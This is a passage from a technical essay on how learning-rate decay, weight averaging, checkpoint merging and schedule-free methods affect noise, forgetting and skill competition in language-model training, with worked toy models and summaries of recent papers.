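When n is much larger than 1/(ηλ), the term on the right becomes negligible. The average of n independent random numbers with variance 1 has variance 1/n, so the excess loss of the averaged weight is about σ²/(2λn), which doesn't depend on the learning rate. With λ = σ = 1 and η = 0.1, the noise floor is 0.026, but averaging 200 successive weights reduces the excess loss to 0.0024, about the same as the floor at η = 0.01.

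The drawback is that an average lags behind the latest weights. In the earlier river example, with 100 steep directions, 2,000 steps at η = 0.1 followed by 200 steps at 0.01 gave a loss of −1.73. If the rate instead stays at 0.1 for those 200 steps, and the final model is the average of the weights over them, the loss along the river has fallen to −2.20 by the end. The average is about 100 steps upstream, which adds 0.10, and noise adds another 0.24, for a total of −1.86. Averaging beats this decay because the weights kept moving quickly to the end. It would do worse on a winding river, since the average of points along a curve lies off the curve.

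*Through the River* (2025) gives the same explanation for why averaging helps language models. It also notes that averaging has a drawback, since it requires keeping an extra copy of the weights in memory during training.

### Merging checkpoints

Averaging can also imitate a decay schedule. Suppose a run saves a checkpoint, saves another after each of the next four updates, and then averages all five. Four of the five checkpoints contain the first update, so the average includes 4/5 of that update. It includes 3/5, 2/5 and 1/5 of the later ones. The average therefore equals the original checkpoint plus the four updates scaled by linearly shrinking factors, as in linear decay. Weighting the checkpoints unequally can imitate other decay shapes.

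Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025) derived this relationship in *WSM* for any decay in which the learning rate never rises. Averaging is not fully equivalent to decay, because the gradients are still computed at the unaveraged weights, and lowering the learning rate would have changed those weights.

One experiment compared checkpoint merging with learning-rate decay on a 16.3-billion-parameter model that uses 1.4 billion parameters for each token. After 10.2 trillion tokens at a constant rate, training continued for another 400 billion tokens of higher-quality data, either with a falling rate or with a constant rate and merged checkpoints. At their best checkpoints, the merged model averaged 63.95 on a set of benchmarks, and the decayed model averaged 62.67. The merged model kept a lead of about 1.2 points after fine-tuning.

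However, the merged model's language-modelling loss was higher, at 0.697 compared with 0.675 for the decayed model. Tian and colleagues suggest that the merged model generalizes better. They may be right, but the noise account is about the loss, which decay lowered more than merging did here.

On ordinary pretraining data, the two methods performed more similarly. At several points between 2 and 10 trillion tokens, merging four checkpoints gave nearly the same benchmark performance as a separate decay lasting 100 billion tokens. Combining the methods, either by merging checkpoints from within a decay or by starting a decay from a merged model, gave no further gain. This would be expected if both methods mostly remove the same noise.

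*Anytime Pretraining* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) compared weight averaging with a well-tuned cosine schedule on models of 150 and 300 million parameters, trained for up to 32 times the usual compute-optimal length. The averaged runs used either a constant learning rate or one that falls as 1/√t. They reached a loss comparable to that of the cosine schedule, and their length did not have to be fixed in advance.

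### Schedule-free training

Checkpoint merging leaves training itself unchanged. Schedule-free learning, which Aaron Defazio and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead uses the average during training. It keeps fast-moving weights z and their running average x, and computes each gradient at a point y between them:

y = (1 − β)z + βx

z ← z − η × (optimizer's step at y)

x ← (1 − c)x + cz

With c = 1/t at step t, x is a plain average of every z so far. β is usually about 0.9, so the method computes gradients at a point close to the average. The finished model is x. Without the mixing in the first line, the method performs very badly.

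The original version also performed worse than ordinary AdamW at large batch sizes. *ScheduleFree+* fixes this by restoring Adam's momentum, which the original had removed. It also gradually increases β on long runs and gives later weights more influence on the average.

How the new version compares with linear decay depends on the length of training. At 1,000 tokens per parameter, it did better at every size tested (120 million to 1 billion parameters). For the smallest model, linear decay needed a 45% longer run to reach the same loss. At 100 tokens per parameter, the new version did better at every size except 2 billion parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, it did better for the smaller models but slightly worse for the larger ones. It also did better than WSD at all three training lengths.

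These results don't show that averaging at a constant rate beats decay. *ScheduleFree+* sets its step size by dividing an estimate of the remaining loss by the size of the gradient, and the step size falls as training progresses. It also handles weight decay differently from the AdamW baseline. Averaging may well account for most of the improvement, but the comparison can't isolate its effect from those of the other changes.

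### AdamW as an average

Even without checkpoint merging, AdamW's weights are already a kind of average. From here on, λ stands for the strength of weight decay instead of curvature. One step of AdamW is

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η m̂/(√v̂ + ε)

Writing u for −m̂/(λ(√v̂ + ε)) turns this into

w ← (1 − ηλ)w + ηλu

Each step keeps a share 1 − ηλ of the old weights and mixes in a share ηλ of the new update u. Every later step then shrinks the share of that update by its own factor of 1 − ηλ. The share of update i in the final weights is therefore

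c_i = η_i λ × ∏_{j>i} (1 − η_j λ)

where the product runs over all later steps j. These shares, plus the share left to the starting weights, add up to 1. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Straight to Zero*, use this formula to explain why decay helps.

The next table shows five steps with unrealistically large values of ηλ. The last column gives the sum of the squared shares, which equals the variance in the final weights if each update has independent noise with variance 1.

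| ηλ over the five steps | Starting weights | Update 1 | Update 2 | Update 3 | Update 4 | Update 5 | Noise variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 throughout | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.063 | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.333 |
| 0.3 throughout | 0.168 | 0.072 | 0.103 | 0.147 | 0.210 | 0.300 | 0.171 |
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.151 | 0.151 | 0.202 | 0.216 | 0.180 | 0.100 | 0.153 |

At a constant learning rate of 0.5, half of the final weights come from the last update. Decaying the learning rate spreads the contributions more evenly across updates and cuts the noise variance by more than half. A constant rate of 0.3 has the same total learning rate as the decaying schedule, but it leaves more noise and keeps more of the random starting weights. With realistic values, such as a learning rate of η = 2 × 10⁻³ and weight decay of λ = 0.1, the averaging covers about 1/(ηλ) = 5,000 steps.

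The formula treats the updates as the same under any schedule, but each update depends on the weights at that step. Bergsma and colleagues present the formula as a conceptual aid, not an exact account of training.

They tested its predictions on models of 111 million to 1.7 billion parameters. For a 610-million-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the lowest loss across all peak rates was 2.711 with a constant rate, 2.591 with linear decay to a tenth of the peak, and 2.571 with linear decay to zero. Decaying to a tenth thus gave 86% of the improvement that decaying to zero gave.

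The benefit of decaying the learning rate to zero grew with longer training. The 610-million-parameter model reached a lower loss after 80 tokens per parameter with decay to zero than after 200 with decay to a tenth, which saves 60% of the compute. Average scores on other tasks were both about 43.5%.

Part of that saving probably comes from the choice of peak rate. Both runs used a peak that the researchers had tuned on a small model, but the best peak for tenfold decay falls as training gets longer. For the 111-million-parameter model at 200 tokens per parameter, decay to zero was 2.8% better than tenfold decay at the shared peak, but only 1.6% better when tenfold decay used its best peak.

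The effect of batch size also supports the noise account. Bergsma and colleagues kept the number of tokens fixed and found that, when batches were larger, decaying the learning rate to zero had a smaller advantage over decaying it tenfold. Larger batches have less noise for decay to remove.

### What noise reduction leaves unexplained

In language models, weight averaging and larger batches can recover nearly all of the gain from decay, up to about the critical batch size. The best evidence is Seesaw, which matched the loss of cosine decay almost exactly while keeping the useful part of each step roughly constant. Averaging comes close to decay in most comparisons and sometimes beats it, though Tian and colleagues' merged model had a loss about 3% higher.

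Averaging is a weaker test than larger batches of whether decay helps by reducing noise, because averaging also cancels movement that isn't random. A weight that hops between +0.05 and −0.05 averages to zero, whether the hops come from noise or from steps that are too long. Larger batches remove only noise, and once the batch is large enough, they no longer match the benefit of decay. This suggests that part of that benefit comes from the shorter steps themselves.

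Bergsma and colleagues found another sign of this at 80 tokens per parameter. At the same peak rate, linear decay to a tenth of the peak gives updates more equal shares in the final weights than WSD does, so the averaging formula predicts less noise and a lower loss for linear decay. But WSD, which decayed to zero, did better at every peak rate they tried. They conclude that a vanishing learning rate has a "separate, independent benefit", and suggest that it lets the weights settle into a minimum after enough exploration.

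## Does a high learning rate make a model forget what it has learned?

Over a long run, gradient noise might move the weights far enough to destroy skills the network has already learned. One can test this by training at different learning rates η and counting the steps until those skills are lost. The count should be proportional to 1/η² if noise causes the damage, and to 1/η if a steady push in one direction does.

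### Steady and random movement

Adam moves each weight by roughly η per step, whatever the size of the gradient. If the gradient keeps the same sign, the moves add up to about ηt after t steps. If the sign is random, most of the moves cancel. The weight's average squared distance from its starting point then grows by η² per step, so the typical distance after t steps is η√t.

Suppose a skill breaks down once the weights have moved a distance D. A steady push gets them there in D/η steps, and noise in (D/η)² steps. With D = 0.01:

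| Learning rate | Steps until a steady push does the damage | Steps until noise does the damage |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 100 | 10,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

Cutting the learning rate slows learning as well as forgetting. Learning is itself a steady push on the weights, so at a tenth of the rate it takes ten times as many steps. A fairer comparison therefore fixes the intrinsic time S = ηt, the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. For a given S, a steady push moves the weights by an amount proportional to S at any learning rate, while noise moves them by an amount proportional to √(ηS). For the same amount of learning, a tenfold cut leaves the movement from a steady push unchanged but shrinks the random movement by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. In this simple picture, a lower rate always makes forgetting slower, but it reduces the forgetting that comes with a given amount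 of learning only if noise causes that forgetting.

Experiments on forgetting also measure at least three different things. A network can lose a skill and have to relearn it. It can keep the skill but lose precision, as when noise keeps its loss slightly above the minimum. Or it can lose the effect of training on a particular batch, so that it does no better on that text than on text it has never seen. A model that has forgotten a French article in this last sense may still read French well.

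### Forgetting half of a grammar

Yilin Luo, Jin Hwa Lee and colleagues tested the two scaling rules in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, which measures the loss of a skill. They used an artificial grammar in which one symbol expands into two, each of those into two more, and so on for four levels, giving a sequence of 16 tokens. The main experiment used 24 symbols at each level, and each could expand into any of six synonymous pairs, like different phrasings of one idea.

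A transformer with 12.6 million parameters learned this grammar over a million steps. The researchers then deleted three of the six pairs for every symbol and continued training on sequences from the reduced grammar for up to 10 million steps. These sequences lacked the deleted pairs but contained nothing new to learn.

The deleted pairs soon fell from half of the network's output to almost none. To test whether the network had also lost their meaning, Luo and colleagues replaced a pair in its context with a deleted synonym and checked whether its internal representation changed. The substitution hardly changed the representation until training had continued for orders of magnitude more steps than the network took to stop producing the pairs.

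They repeated the experiment at learning rates η of 3 × 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁴ and 3 × 10⁻⁴. The three curves for the network's output coincided when plotted against ηt, as expected if a steady push suppressed the deleted pairs. The curves for its understanding coincided when plotted against η²t, but not against ηt. At the highest rate, the output therefore changed ten times sooner than at the lowest, and the understanding decayed a hundred times sooner. Late in training, the distance between the weights and their pretrained values also grew as √t.

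In a second test, they tried to remove the average gradient and leave only the noise. They changed the loss to ignore any wrong token whose score was already far enough below the top score. This stopped training from pushing the deleted pairs down further, and their share of the output levelled off at a small value. The representations still decayed along the same curve, which rules out continued suppression as the cause, though perhaps not every other steady push from the gradient.

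A third experiment changed how far the weights could drift. A sufficiently strong pull towards the pretrained weights preserved the model's understanding of deleted pairs for the whole run, although the model's output of those pairs still fell as quickly as before. Ordinary weight decay instead moves the weights away from their pretrained values over about 1/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay coefficient. When this was shorter than the time noise would take to erase the understanding, the understanding disappeared in about 1/(ηλ) steps. Most language models are trained with weight decay, so the time to forget may in practice be proportional to 1/η, even where noise alone would make it proportional to 1/η².

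The two stages also appeared in natural language. Luo and colleagues trained a model of 34 million parameters on documents that mixed English and French sentences, then continued with English only. The model began producing much less French well before step 100. After about 100 steps, its representations of French sentences became more like those of the same sentences with the words shuffled, which suggests it was losing the ability to process them. When they reintroduced French before that point, the model recovered it at once, but relearning was much slower if they waited until later. An English–Turkish model behaved similarly. They fine-tuned these models at a single learning rate, though, so the experiments replicate the two stages but don't test the 1/η² rule.

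### Forgetting without noise

Slow forgetting may also have causes other than noise. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) taught a transformer facts about fictional people, then trained it only on facts about new people. One group of old facts had answers (towns, employers and so on) from the same range as the new answers, while a second group had answers from a different range. Recall of the second group fell to 12%, partly recovered without further training on those facts, and then slowly declined.

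When accuracy on the old facts was at its lowest, the correct answer still ranked first among the old group's possible answers for 86% of these facts. The network had kept most of what it had learned, but a shift common to all the old facts had tilted every answer towards the new group. The network undid much of this shift once it had learned the new facts. Across three learning rates and three batch sizes, the low point came between steps 34 and 100, but always when the network had learned between 36% and 44% of the new facts. A lower learning rate delayed the collapse by slowing the learning that caused it, as expected if that learning steadily pushes answers towards the new group.

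Palit and colleagues attribute the later erosion to interference between individual facts, in which learning a new fact also slightly changes what the network has learned about similar old ones. When a simplified version of their network got an old fact wrong, it gave the answer to the most similar new fact twice as often as the answer to a random new one, a pattern that pure noise would not produce. In their equations, the erosion occurs even with infinitely small steps and no batch noise, so this kind of forgetting would occur at any learning rate. However, their tests of different rates timed only the collapse, not the erosion.

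Both accounts can be right. The grammar network had nothing new to learn, so little besides noise could disturb it, whereas learning facts about new people kept interfering with the old facts.

*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that holds the amount of learning roughly fixed. The researchers trained models of 6 million parameters on English until they reached a set loss, then fine-tuned them on Spanish at various rates, stopping each run at the same Spanish loss. Lower fine-tuning rates caused less forgetting of English. A steady push alone would have done the same damage at every rate, so noise, or some other effect of large steps, must account for part of it. Lowering the rate had diminishing returns, as one would expect if the rest came from a steady push. (High rates during pretraining have the opposite effect and make later forgetting milder, according to both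 this paper and *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026).)

The model could learn Spanish at a high learning rate with little forgetting when the researchers mixed in some of the original English data. This matters for pretraining, where the old data stays in the training mix throughout.

### What practice changes

Fine-tuning on narrowed data is a poor model of forgetting in pretraining, where nearly every skill keeps coming up and, each time one does, the gradient pulls the weights back towards values that suit it.

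The one-weight model from the section on gradient noise can show what difference this makes. Let a skill's own loss be ½x², and suppose it comes up in a fraction q of the data, so that it adds ½qx² to the total loss. Noise from the rest of the data, with variance σ², also moves x. Balancing the pull against the noise as before gives

average loss on the skill ≈ ησ²/(4q)

With σ = 1 and η = 0.01, a skill that is always in use has an average loss of 0.0025. A skill that comes up 1% of the time has an average loss of 0.25, 100 times as high, because noise has longer to move the weight between corrections. Weighted by how often each skill comes up, both add 0.0025 to the total loss.

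For skills that the data still exercises, forgetting through noise is the same effect as the noise floor. The network loses precision, and a lower learning rate restores it. If a skill never comes up, as in the grammar experiment, q is zero and nothing pulls the weight back. A lower learning rate can then slow the damage but can't repair it. The fall in loss during a cooldown must therefore come mostly from skills that are still in the data.

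Rare skills also recover slowly. If the learning rate drops from 0.01 to 0.001 for 2,000 steps, a skill that is always in use loses about 98% of its excess noise, while one used 1% of the time loses only about 4%. If a lower rate helped only by letting noise fade, a short cooldown would do little for rare skills. These figures depend on the assumption that noise affects both skills equally, which may not be true in real networks.

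### Which batches does the finished model remember?

Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, studied how the effects of individual batches fade during ordinary pretraining. After training, they ran the model on its training batches in their original order and recorded the loss on each. All the batches came from the same mix of data, so apart from random variation, the losses differed only because the model saw the batches at different times. They collected 600 of these training re-evaluation curves from models with 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters, trained on 20 to 1,280 tokens per parameter.

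The finished model usually does about as well on the earliest training batches as on text it has never seen. It does better on batches from some later stretch of training, though not necessarily best on the last ones. In one set of runs, the learning rate fell to 1% of its peak after 70% of training. The model fitted batches from just before this drop best. It fitted later batches less well because the tiny steps they produced changed it little.

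Meanwhile, the loss on new text fell steadily after the learning rate dropped, so the model's general performance improved. The benefit of a low rate therefore can't come from better memory of recent batches, because the model retained those batches less well than the ones before them.

Bergsma and colleagues also used the curves to decide where in a run to put the best data. They trained a 610-million-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, 5 billion of which came from a blend rich in code. For each of three schedules they trained ten models, with the code-rich tokens in a different tenth of the run each time. With every schedule, the loss on held-out code was lowest when those tokens sat at the low point of the curve. For the schedule with the sudden drop, that point came before the drop, even though the training loss fell fastest after it. Similarly, when they trained a 3.9-billion-parameter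 model further, maths-heavy text helped more halfway through the extra training than at the end, at all three peak learning rates they tried.

Training on maths problems at the end of training improved the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 on a maths benchmark, but not the 405-billion-parameter version. The larger model's final phase covered only 40 million tokens, or about three steps at its batch size, while the learning rate fell from 8 × 10⁻⁷ to zero. It could hardly have learned anything from so few steps at such a low rate, which may explain the difference.

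The shape of a curve is predictable from the AdamW averaging formula, which gives each update's share c in the final weights, together with a correction for age. If f is the fraction of training that was complete when the batch arrived, and c is rescaled, the predicted loss follows

1 − √c × f^m

where a larger m means that early batches count for less. With m = 2, a batch from halfway through the run makes a dip only a quarter as deep as its share alone would suggest. Predictions from this formula had a correlation of about 0.98 with the measured curves. The correction is needed because an update that suited the network early on may no longer suit it after the other weights have changed.

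For a given schedule, the curve's shape depended mainly on 1/(ηλ) as a fraction of the run's length. Changing the learning rate η, the weight decay λ or the batch size had nearly the same effect if it changed this fraction by the same amount. Traces therefore last for a number of steps proportional to 1/η, so a tenfold cut in the learning rate makes them last ten times as long. But the model also learns ten times more slowly, so it retains no more for the same amount of learning.

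A schedule could lower the learning rate fast enough to flatten the curve, so that the model remembered every batch equally well. Bergsma and colleagues advise against this because such schedules have done worse than gentler ones. They argue that "some forgetting is actually desirable", since gradients computed early in training grow stale as the network changes. The group's earlier work also found that the best averaging period covers a smaller share of longer training runs. These findings are a good reason not to treat slower forgetting as the purpose of decay.

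### Earlier studies of forgetting in training

*Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (2022) reports a related pattern in image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, with the learning rate cut tenfold every 30 passes through the data. The network forgot examples much more slowly if it saw them just before a cut. This makes sense, because each of those examples moved the weights ten times as far as any example after the cut. But for about two passes after a cut, forgetting was faster than usual, which this explanation doesn't predict. The researchers suggest that the network is less stable just after the rate changes.

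In *The AdEMAMix Optimizer*, Pagliardini, Ablin and Grangier (2024) tested how quickly a language model with 110 million parameters forgets a batch of training data. They trained one model without the batch, inserted it at different points in other runs, and compared the models' losses on it. The loss fell immediately after a model saw the batch, then rose back towards that of the model that never saw it. At the end of training, models remembered batches better if they had seen them late, and Bergsma and colleagues report that Pagliardini's group considered learning-rate decay the main reason. Models trained with AdEMAMix, which adds a much slower running average of gradients to Adam, forgot more slowly and also reached lower losses. The slower forgetting may not have caused the lower losses, because the slower average also changes the direction of every step.

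A model can forget training examples even after seeing them many times. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How much can we forget about Data Contamination?*, planted benchmark questions in the training data of a 124-million-parameter model, up to 144 times each. After about 12 billion more tokens of other text, the model did no better on those questions than on ones it had never seen. When they planted questions in the training data of a partly trained billion-parameter model, its accuracy on them rose by 15 percentage points, but 84% of this gain disappeared within 0.5% of the remaining training. Weight decay limits how long the effect of old updates can last, because it keeps shrinking them, but the models forgot well before that limit, evidently because new data overwrote what they had learned.

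Some measures can miss forgetting entirely. Liao, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Forgetting in Large Language Model Pre-Training*, trained a model on one collection of text and then on a similar one. Perplexity on the first collection continued to fall after the switch, so the model appeared to forget nothing. But it became markedly worse at recalling names and details that were common in the first collection and rare in the second, and it recovered them only slowly. Perplexity averages over all tokens, so common words can mask the loss of particular facts. The experiment didn't vary the learning rate, so it doesn't show whether a lower rate would have helped.

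### Facts gained and lost as the rate falls

Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, counted the facts that a model learned and forgot during pretraining. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tested it every 20,000 steps with questions about people, places and works. They counted a fact as learned if the model got it wrong at the start of an interval and right at the end, and as forgotten if the reverse happened.

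The model gained and lost facts throughout training. It even forgot some that had come up more than a thousand times in the interval. The share of facts learned was largest in the last interval, when the cosine schedule had brought the learning rate to its lowest. This held for both common and rare facts, but not for every type of fact. The share for facts about people's religions, for example, peaked earlier.

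Gottesman and colleagues conclude from this only that learning did not track the learning rate. The result is consistent with the idea that a low rate protects knowledge, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the rate from that of the length of training, because the last interval had both the lowest rate and the most training before it. A model that already knows a lot about a subject may find further facts easier to learn at any rate. Separating the two effects would require a second run from the same checkpoint that kept the rate high over the same data.

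Even then, the count would not distinguish learning a new fact from becoming more precise about one already learned. If a model on average gives the right answer only a slightly higher probability than a wrong one, noise in the weights will sometimes put the wrong one first. Lowering the learning rate would make such answers reliably correct, and the test would count the facts as newly learned although the model had already learned them. Tracking the probability of the right answer, and not only whether it ranked first, would help distinguish these cases.

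## How does the learning rate affect competition between skills?

Noise and forgetting degrade skills a network already has. A high learning rate may also slow the learning of new skills, because the jitter of learned skills uses up part of every update. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu and colleagues developed this idea using two simplified models of training.

### Skills as directions

In the Geometry model, each skill is a direction in the space of all the weights. The level of skill i is the distance the weights w have moved along its direction t_i from their starting point w₀:

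s_i = (w − w₀) · t_i

Skill i has a level s_i that starts at 0 and reaches 1 when the skill is fully learned. Its unlearned part is u_i = 1 − s_i, and the total loss is Σ p_i u_i², where p_i is how often examples in the data require the skill. The skills' directions in weight space are random and at right angles to each other, so each skill depends a little on nearly every weight.

Skill i contributes a gradient proportional to p_i u_i. SGD adds up these contributions, and because their directions are at right angles, progress on one skill doesn't affect the others. Sign descent keeps only the sign of the total at each weight. Suppose two skills have frequencies of 0.95 and 0.05 and the network has learned neither. The common skill's gradient is typically 19 times as large, so the sign of the total matches the sign of the common skill's gradient at about 98% of the weights. It matches the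 sign of the rare skill's gradient at about 52%, barely better than chance.

Liu and colleagues trained a model with 1,000 weights on two skills, using three pairs of frequencies: 0.5 and 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.95 and 0.05. With SGD, the time to learn the second skill was roughly inversely proportional to its frequency. With sign descent, the second skill took at most about twice as long to learn as the first, however rare it was. Adam's results fell between those of SGD and sign descent.

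The factor of two arises because sign descent learns the skills one after the other. Once the network has learned the common skill, that skill's gradient almost vanishes, and the rare skill's gradient determines the signs. Every weight moves by η, however small the gradient, so learning the rare skill then takes as many steps as learning the common one did. Liu and colleagues call this the Domino effect. In simulations with up to ten skills, the effect was clear only for the first few, and only when frequencies fell steeply from one skill to the next.

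The same effect appeared in a small neural network trained with Adam on two parity tasks, in which the network had to determine whether a few chosen bits contained an odd number of ones. One task was ten times as common as the other, but the rarer one took only about twice as long to learn.

### Competition needs shared weights

The first section's toy loss, x² + 0.1y², showed no competition because x and y were separate weights and sign descent moved both by the full η. Liu and colleagues tested a version with four terms, each a tenth as large as the one before. Sign descent reduced all four terms at the same pace when each had its own weight, but one after another when the problem was rotated so that every weight affected all four. SGD behaved the same in both cases.

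Sign descent can greatly help rare skills when each skill has its own weights. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (Kunstner and Bach, 2025) studies a model that predicts the next token from the current one alone, with a separate weight for each pair of tokens. In ordinary text, the k-th most common word has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/k. On such data, the number of steps needed to reach a good solution grows almost in proportion to vocabulary size with gradient descent, but only with the square root of vocabulary size with sign descent. For typical vocabularies, this makes sign descent about 100 times faster.

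In a language model, the weights at the input and output are largely specific to individual tokens, while all tokens share the layers in between. Competition for signs should therefore be strongest in the middle layers.

Liu and colleagues trained a real network with Adam to output the squares of two numbers, x and y, where y was zero in 99% of the examples. In almost all of 100 runs, the network took at least twice as long to learn to square y as to square x. When they split the network into two unconnected halves, one for each number, the two times were about equal in most runs.

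A network can also learn skills in sequence because one builds on another. Liu and colleagues trained a network on three parity tasks, the third of which combined the first two. It started learning the third as soon as it had mastered the others. When they replaced the third task with an unrelated one of the same size, the network learned it much later, so it must have been reusing the first two skills. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) tracked simple skills in nine language models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. All nine learned the skills in a similar order, with each skill coming after those it builds on. Sequential learning therefore happens outside toy models, but this is weak evidence for competition, since dependencies could produce the same order.

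### The Resource model

The Resource model drops the individual weights and describes only how much of each update goes to each skill:

du_i/dt = −η_eff × p_i u_i / (Σ p_j u_j + N₀)

Here η_eff is the learning rate multiplied by a constant, and t is time in training steps. Each skill's share of the update is proportional to its gradient, p_i u_i. N₀ stands for wasted resources, the part of the update that advances no skill.

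Dividing one skill's equation by another's cancels both η_eff and the denominator. The learning rate therefore changes how fast the network learns skills but not their order. With frequencies of 0.95 and 0.05, the network has learned about 22% of the rare skill by the time it has learned 99% of the common one, whatever the learning rate. This makes the best schedule easy to find, because the rate that gives the fastest progress now can't harm progress later.

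Waste mainly delays rare skills. The time lost to it before only u_i of a skill remains is

N₀ ln(1/u_i) / (p_i η_eff)

which is inversely proportional to the skill's frequency. The table shows how long the network takes to learn 99% of each skill, where one unit is the time it would take to learn one skill alone without waste.

| Wasted resources N₀ | Common skill (0.95) | Rare skill (0.05) |
|---|---|---|
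| 0 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 0.01 | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 11.2 |

Without waste, sign descent takes less than twice as long to learn the rare skill as the common one. With N₀ = 0.1, it takes more than six times as long and loses much of its advantage over SGD.

Liu and colleagues estimated N₀ by adjusting it until the Resource model's learning curves matched those of the Geometry model. Lower learning rates gave a smaller N₀, while adding noise to the gradients or using smaller batches gave a larger one. Changing the settings of Adam's running averages could also change N₀. It stayed the same when they changed how steeply skill frequencies fell or increased the number of skills from 10 to 100, so N₀ seems to depend on the training method, not the data.

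One proposed explanation is that, at a high learning rate, a learned skill keeps jittering around its best value, which gives it a gradient again and so a share of the next update.

### The best learning rate

A higher rate makes each update larger but also wastes more of it. Write U for the unlearned total, Σ p_j u_j. At a given moment, every skill's speed is proportional to

η / (U + N₀)

Suppose N₀ = aη² for some constant a. Setting the derivative with respect to η to zero gives U + aη² = 2aη², so the best rate is

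η* = √(U/a)

At this rate, N₀ equals U, so half the resources are wasted. As the network learns, U falls and so does η*. If U falls a hundredfold, η* falls tenfold.

For example, if a = 10⁶, the best rate is 10⁻³ at the start of training, when U = 1, and 10⁻⁴ once U has fallen to 0.01. At that point, a network training at 10⁻³ wastes 99% of each update. Cutting the rate to 10⁻⁴ makes it learn five times as fast, even though its steps are a tenth as long. Another tenfold cut, to 10⁻⁵, would slow learning to the same speed as at 10⁻³, because little of each update would be wasted but the steps would be too short.

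If N₀ is instead proportional to η, say N₀ = bη, the speed is proportional to η/(U + bη). This rises with η and levels off at 1/b, so a lower rate never speeds up learning. More generally, a best rate exists only if N₀ grows faster than η:

| Growth of N₀ | Share wasted at the best rate | Fall in best rate when U falls 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| η | no best rate | none |
| η^1.5 | 67% | 22-fold |
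| η² | 50% | 10-fold |
| η³ | 33% | 4.6-fold |

The competition argument for decay therefore depends on how fast N₀ grows. (Liu and colleagues note in a footnote that the finite length of real steps is a separate reason to lower the rate late in training.)

### Does waste grow fast enough?

Liu and colleagues conclude that N₀ probably grows faster than linearly in large language models, reasoning that learning rate decay would otherwise be unnecessary. This argument is circular as evidence for their explanation, since decay could be necessary for other reasons, such as the noise floor.

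No one seems to have measured N₀ in a language model since. Doing so would be hard because calculating U requires dividing real data into skills, and the paper gives no method for that. A few months later, four of the paper's five authors explained decay differently in their work on the learning rate as a temperature. That work attributes the benefit of decay to fading noise in steep directions and doesn't mention wasted resources.

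Liu and colleagues' later work gives a way to estimate how jitter grows. For sign descent near a minimum, they found that the typical displacement of a weight grows as √η when gradient noise is strong, as η when there is none, and never faster than η in between. If waste is proportional to the gradients that jitter causes, N₀ should not grow faster than η either, and the argument for decay fails.

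Suppose that, in the Geometry model without noise, the network has learned skill 1 and is still learning skill 2. As long as η_eff is below 2p₂u₂/p₁, skill 1 stays at its best value and skill 2 advances by almost η_eff per step. Above that threshold, skill 1 oscillates around its best value, which uses just enough of the update to hold skill 2's progress at 2p₂u₂/p₁ per step. With frequencies p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1 and a tenth of skill 2 left to learn (u₂ = 0.1), this limit is about 0.022 per step. Raising the learning rate further neither speeds up nor slows down skill 2, as the Resource model predicts when N₀ is proportional to η.

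Gradient noise also takes up some of the signs directly, even when no learned skill is jittering. A lower learning rate doesn't reduce this kind of waste, which may be why N₀ depended on the learning rate only when the rate was not too small.

Jitter could still grow faster than η in real networks, although the simple models give no reason to expect it. With SGD, this happens when the learning rate is close to the stability threshold, and language models tend to stay near Adam's equivalent of that threshold on the plateau.

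The GPT-2 runs from the same later work provide a rough test. They used plateau rates of 3, 6 and 12 × 10⁻⁴, and their losses roughly lined up when plotted against intrinsic time. In the Resource model, progress per unit of intrinsic time is proportional to U/(U + N₀). If N₀ grew as η² and 6 × 10⁻⁴ were the best rate, this fraction would be 0.8 at the lowest rate and 0.2 at the highest. The runs at the lowest rate would have made four times as much progress as those at the highest in the same intrinsic time. In fact, their losses were only slightly lower, so little of each update can have been wasted. However, these runs covered only the early part of training, when U is large and the theory also predicts little waste.

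Competition also can't explain why learning rate decay helps networks trained with SGD, such as the image classifiers of the 2010s. In the Geometry model, skills at right angles don't compete under SGD at any learning rate.

### More skills than dimensions

The model so far assumes that skills are independent and that each improves in a straight line through weight space. Liu and colleagues suspect that language models have more skills than they have room for. If so, their directions can't all be at right angles, and a step that improves one skill can damage another, even under SGD.

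To allow for this, they replace p_i u_i at the top of the Resource equation with a sum over all skills:

Σ C_ik p_k u_k

where C_ik = t_i · t_k measures the overlap between two directions. It is 1 for a skill with itself, positive for skills that help each other and negative for skills that conflict.

If two skills have frequencies of 0.9 and 0.1 and an overlap of −0.5, the sum for the rare skill starts at 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = −0.35. Because this is negative, training on the common skill makes the network worse at the rare one. The rare skill begins to recover only when the unlearned part of the common skill falls to about two-ninths of the unlearned part of the rare skill.

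Liu and colleagues simulated up to 100 skills in a model with ten weights. Some skills improved and then got worse, while others got worse and then improved. The model never learned some skills, and it ended up performing worse than chance on a few. Both simplified models showed these patterns.

Lowering the learning rate can't resolve such conflicts. In the equation, a lower rate slows one skill's progress and the harm it does to another skill by the same factor. Conflict also changes the predicted best rate. Skills that the network can never fully learn keep U well above zero, so √(U/a) levels off instead of continuing to fall. Competition then gives no reason to decay the rate all the way to zero, although Bergsma and colleagues found that this works better than stopping at a tenth of the peak.

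### When gains on some tokens cancel losses on others

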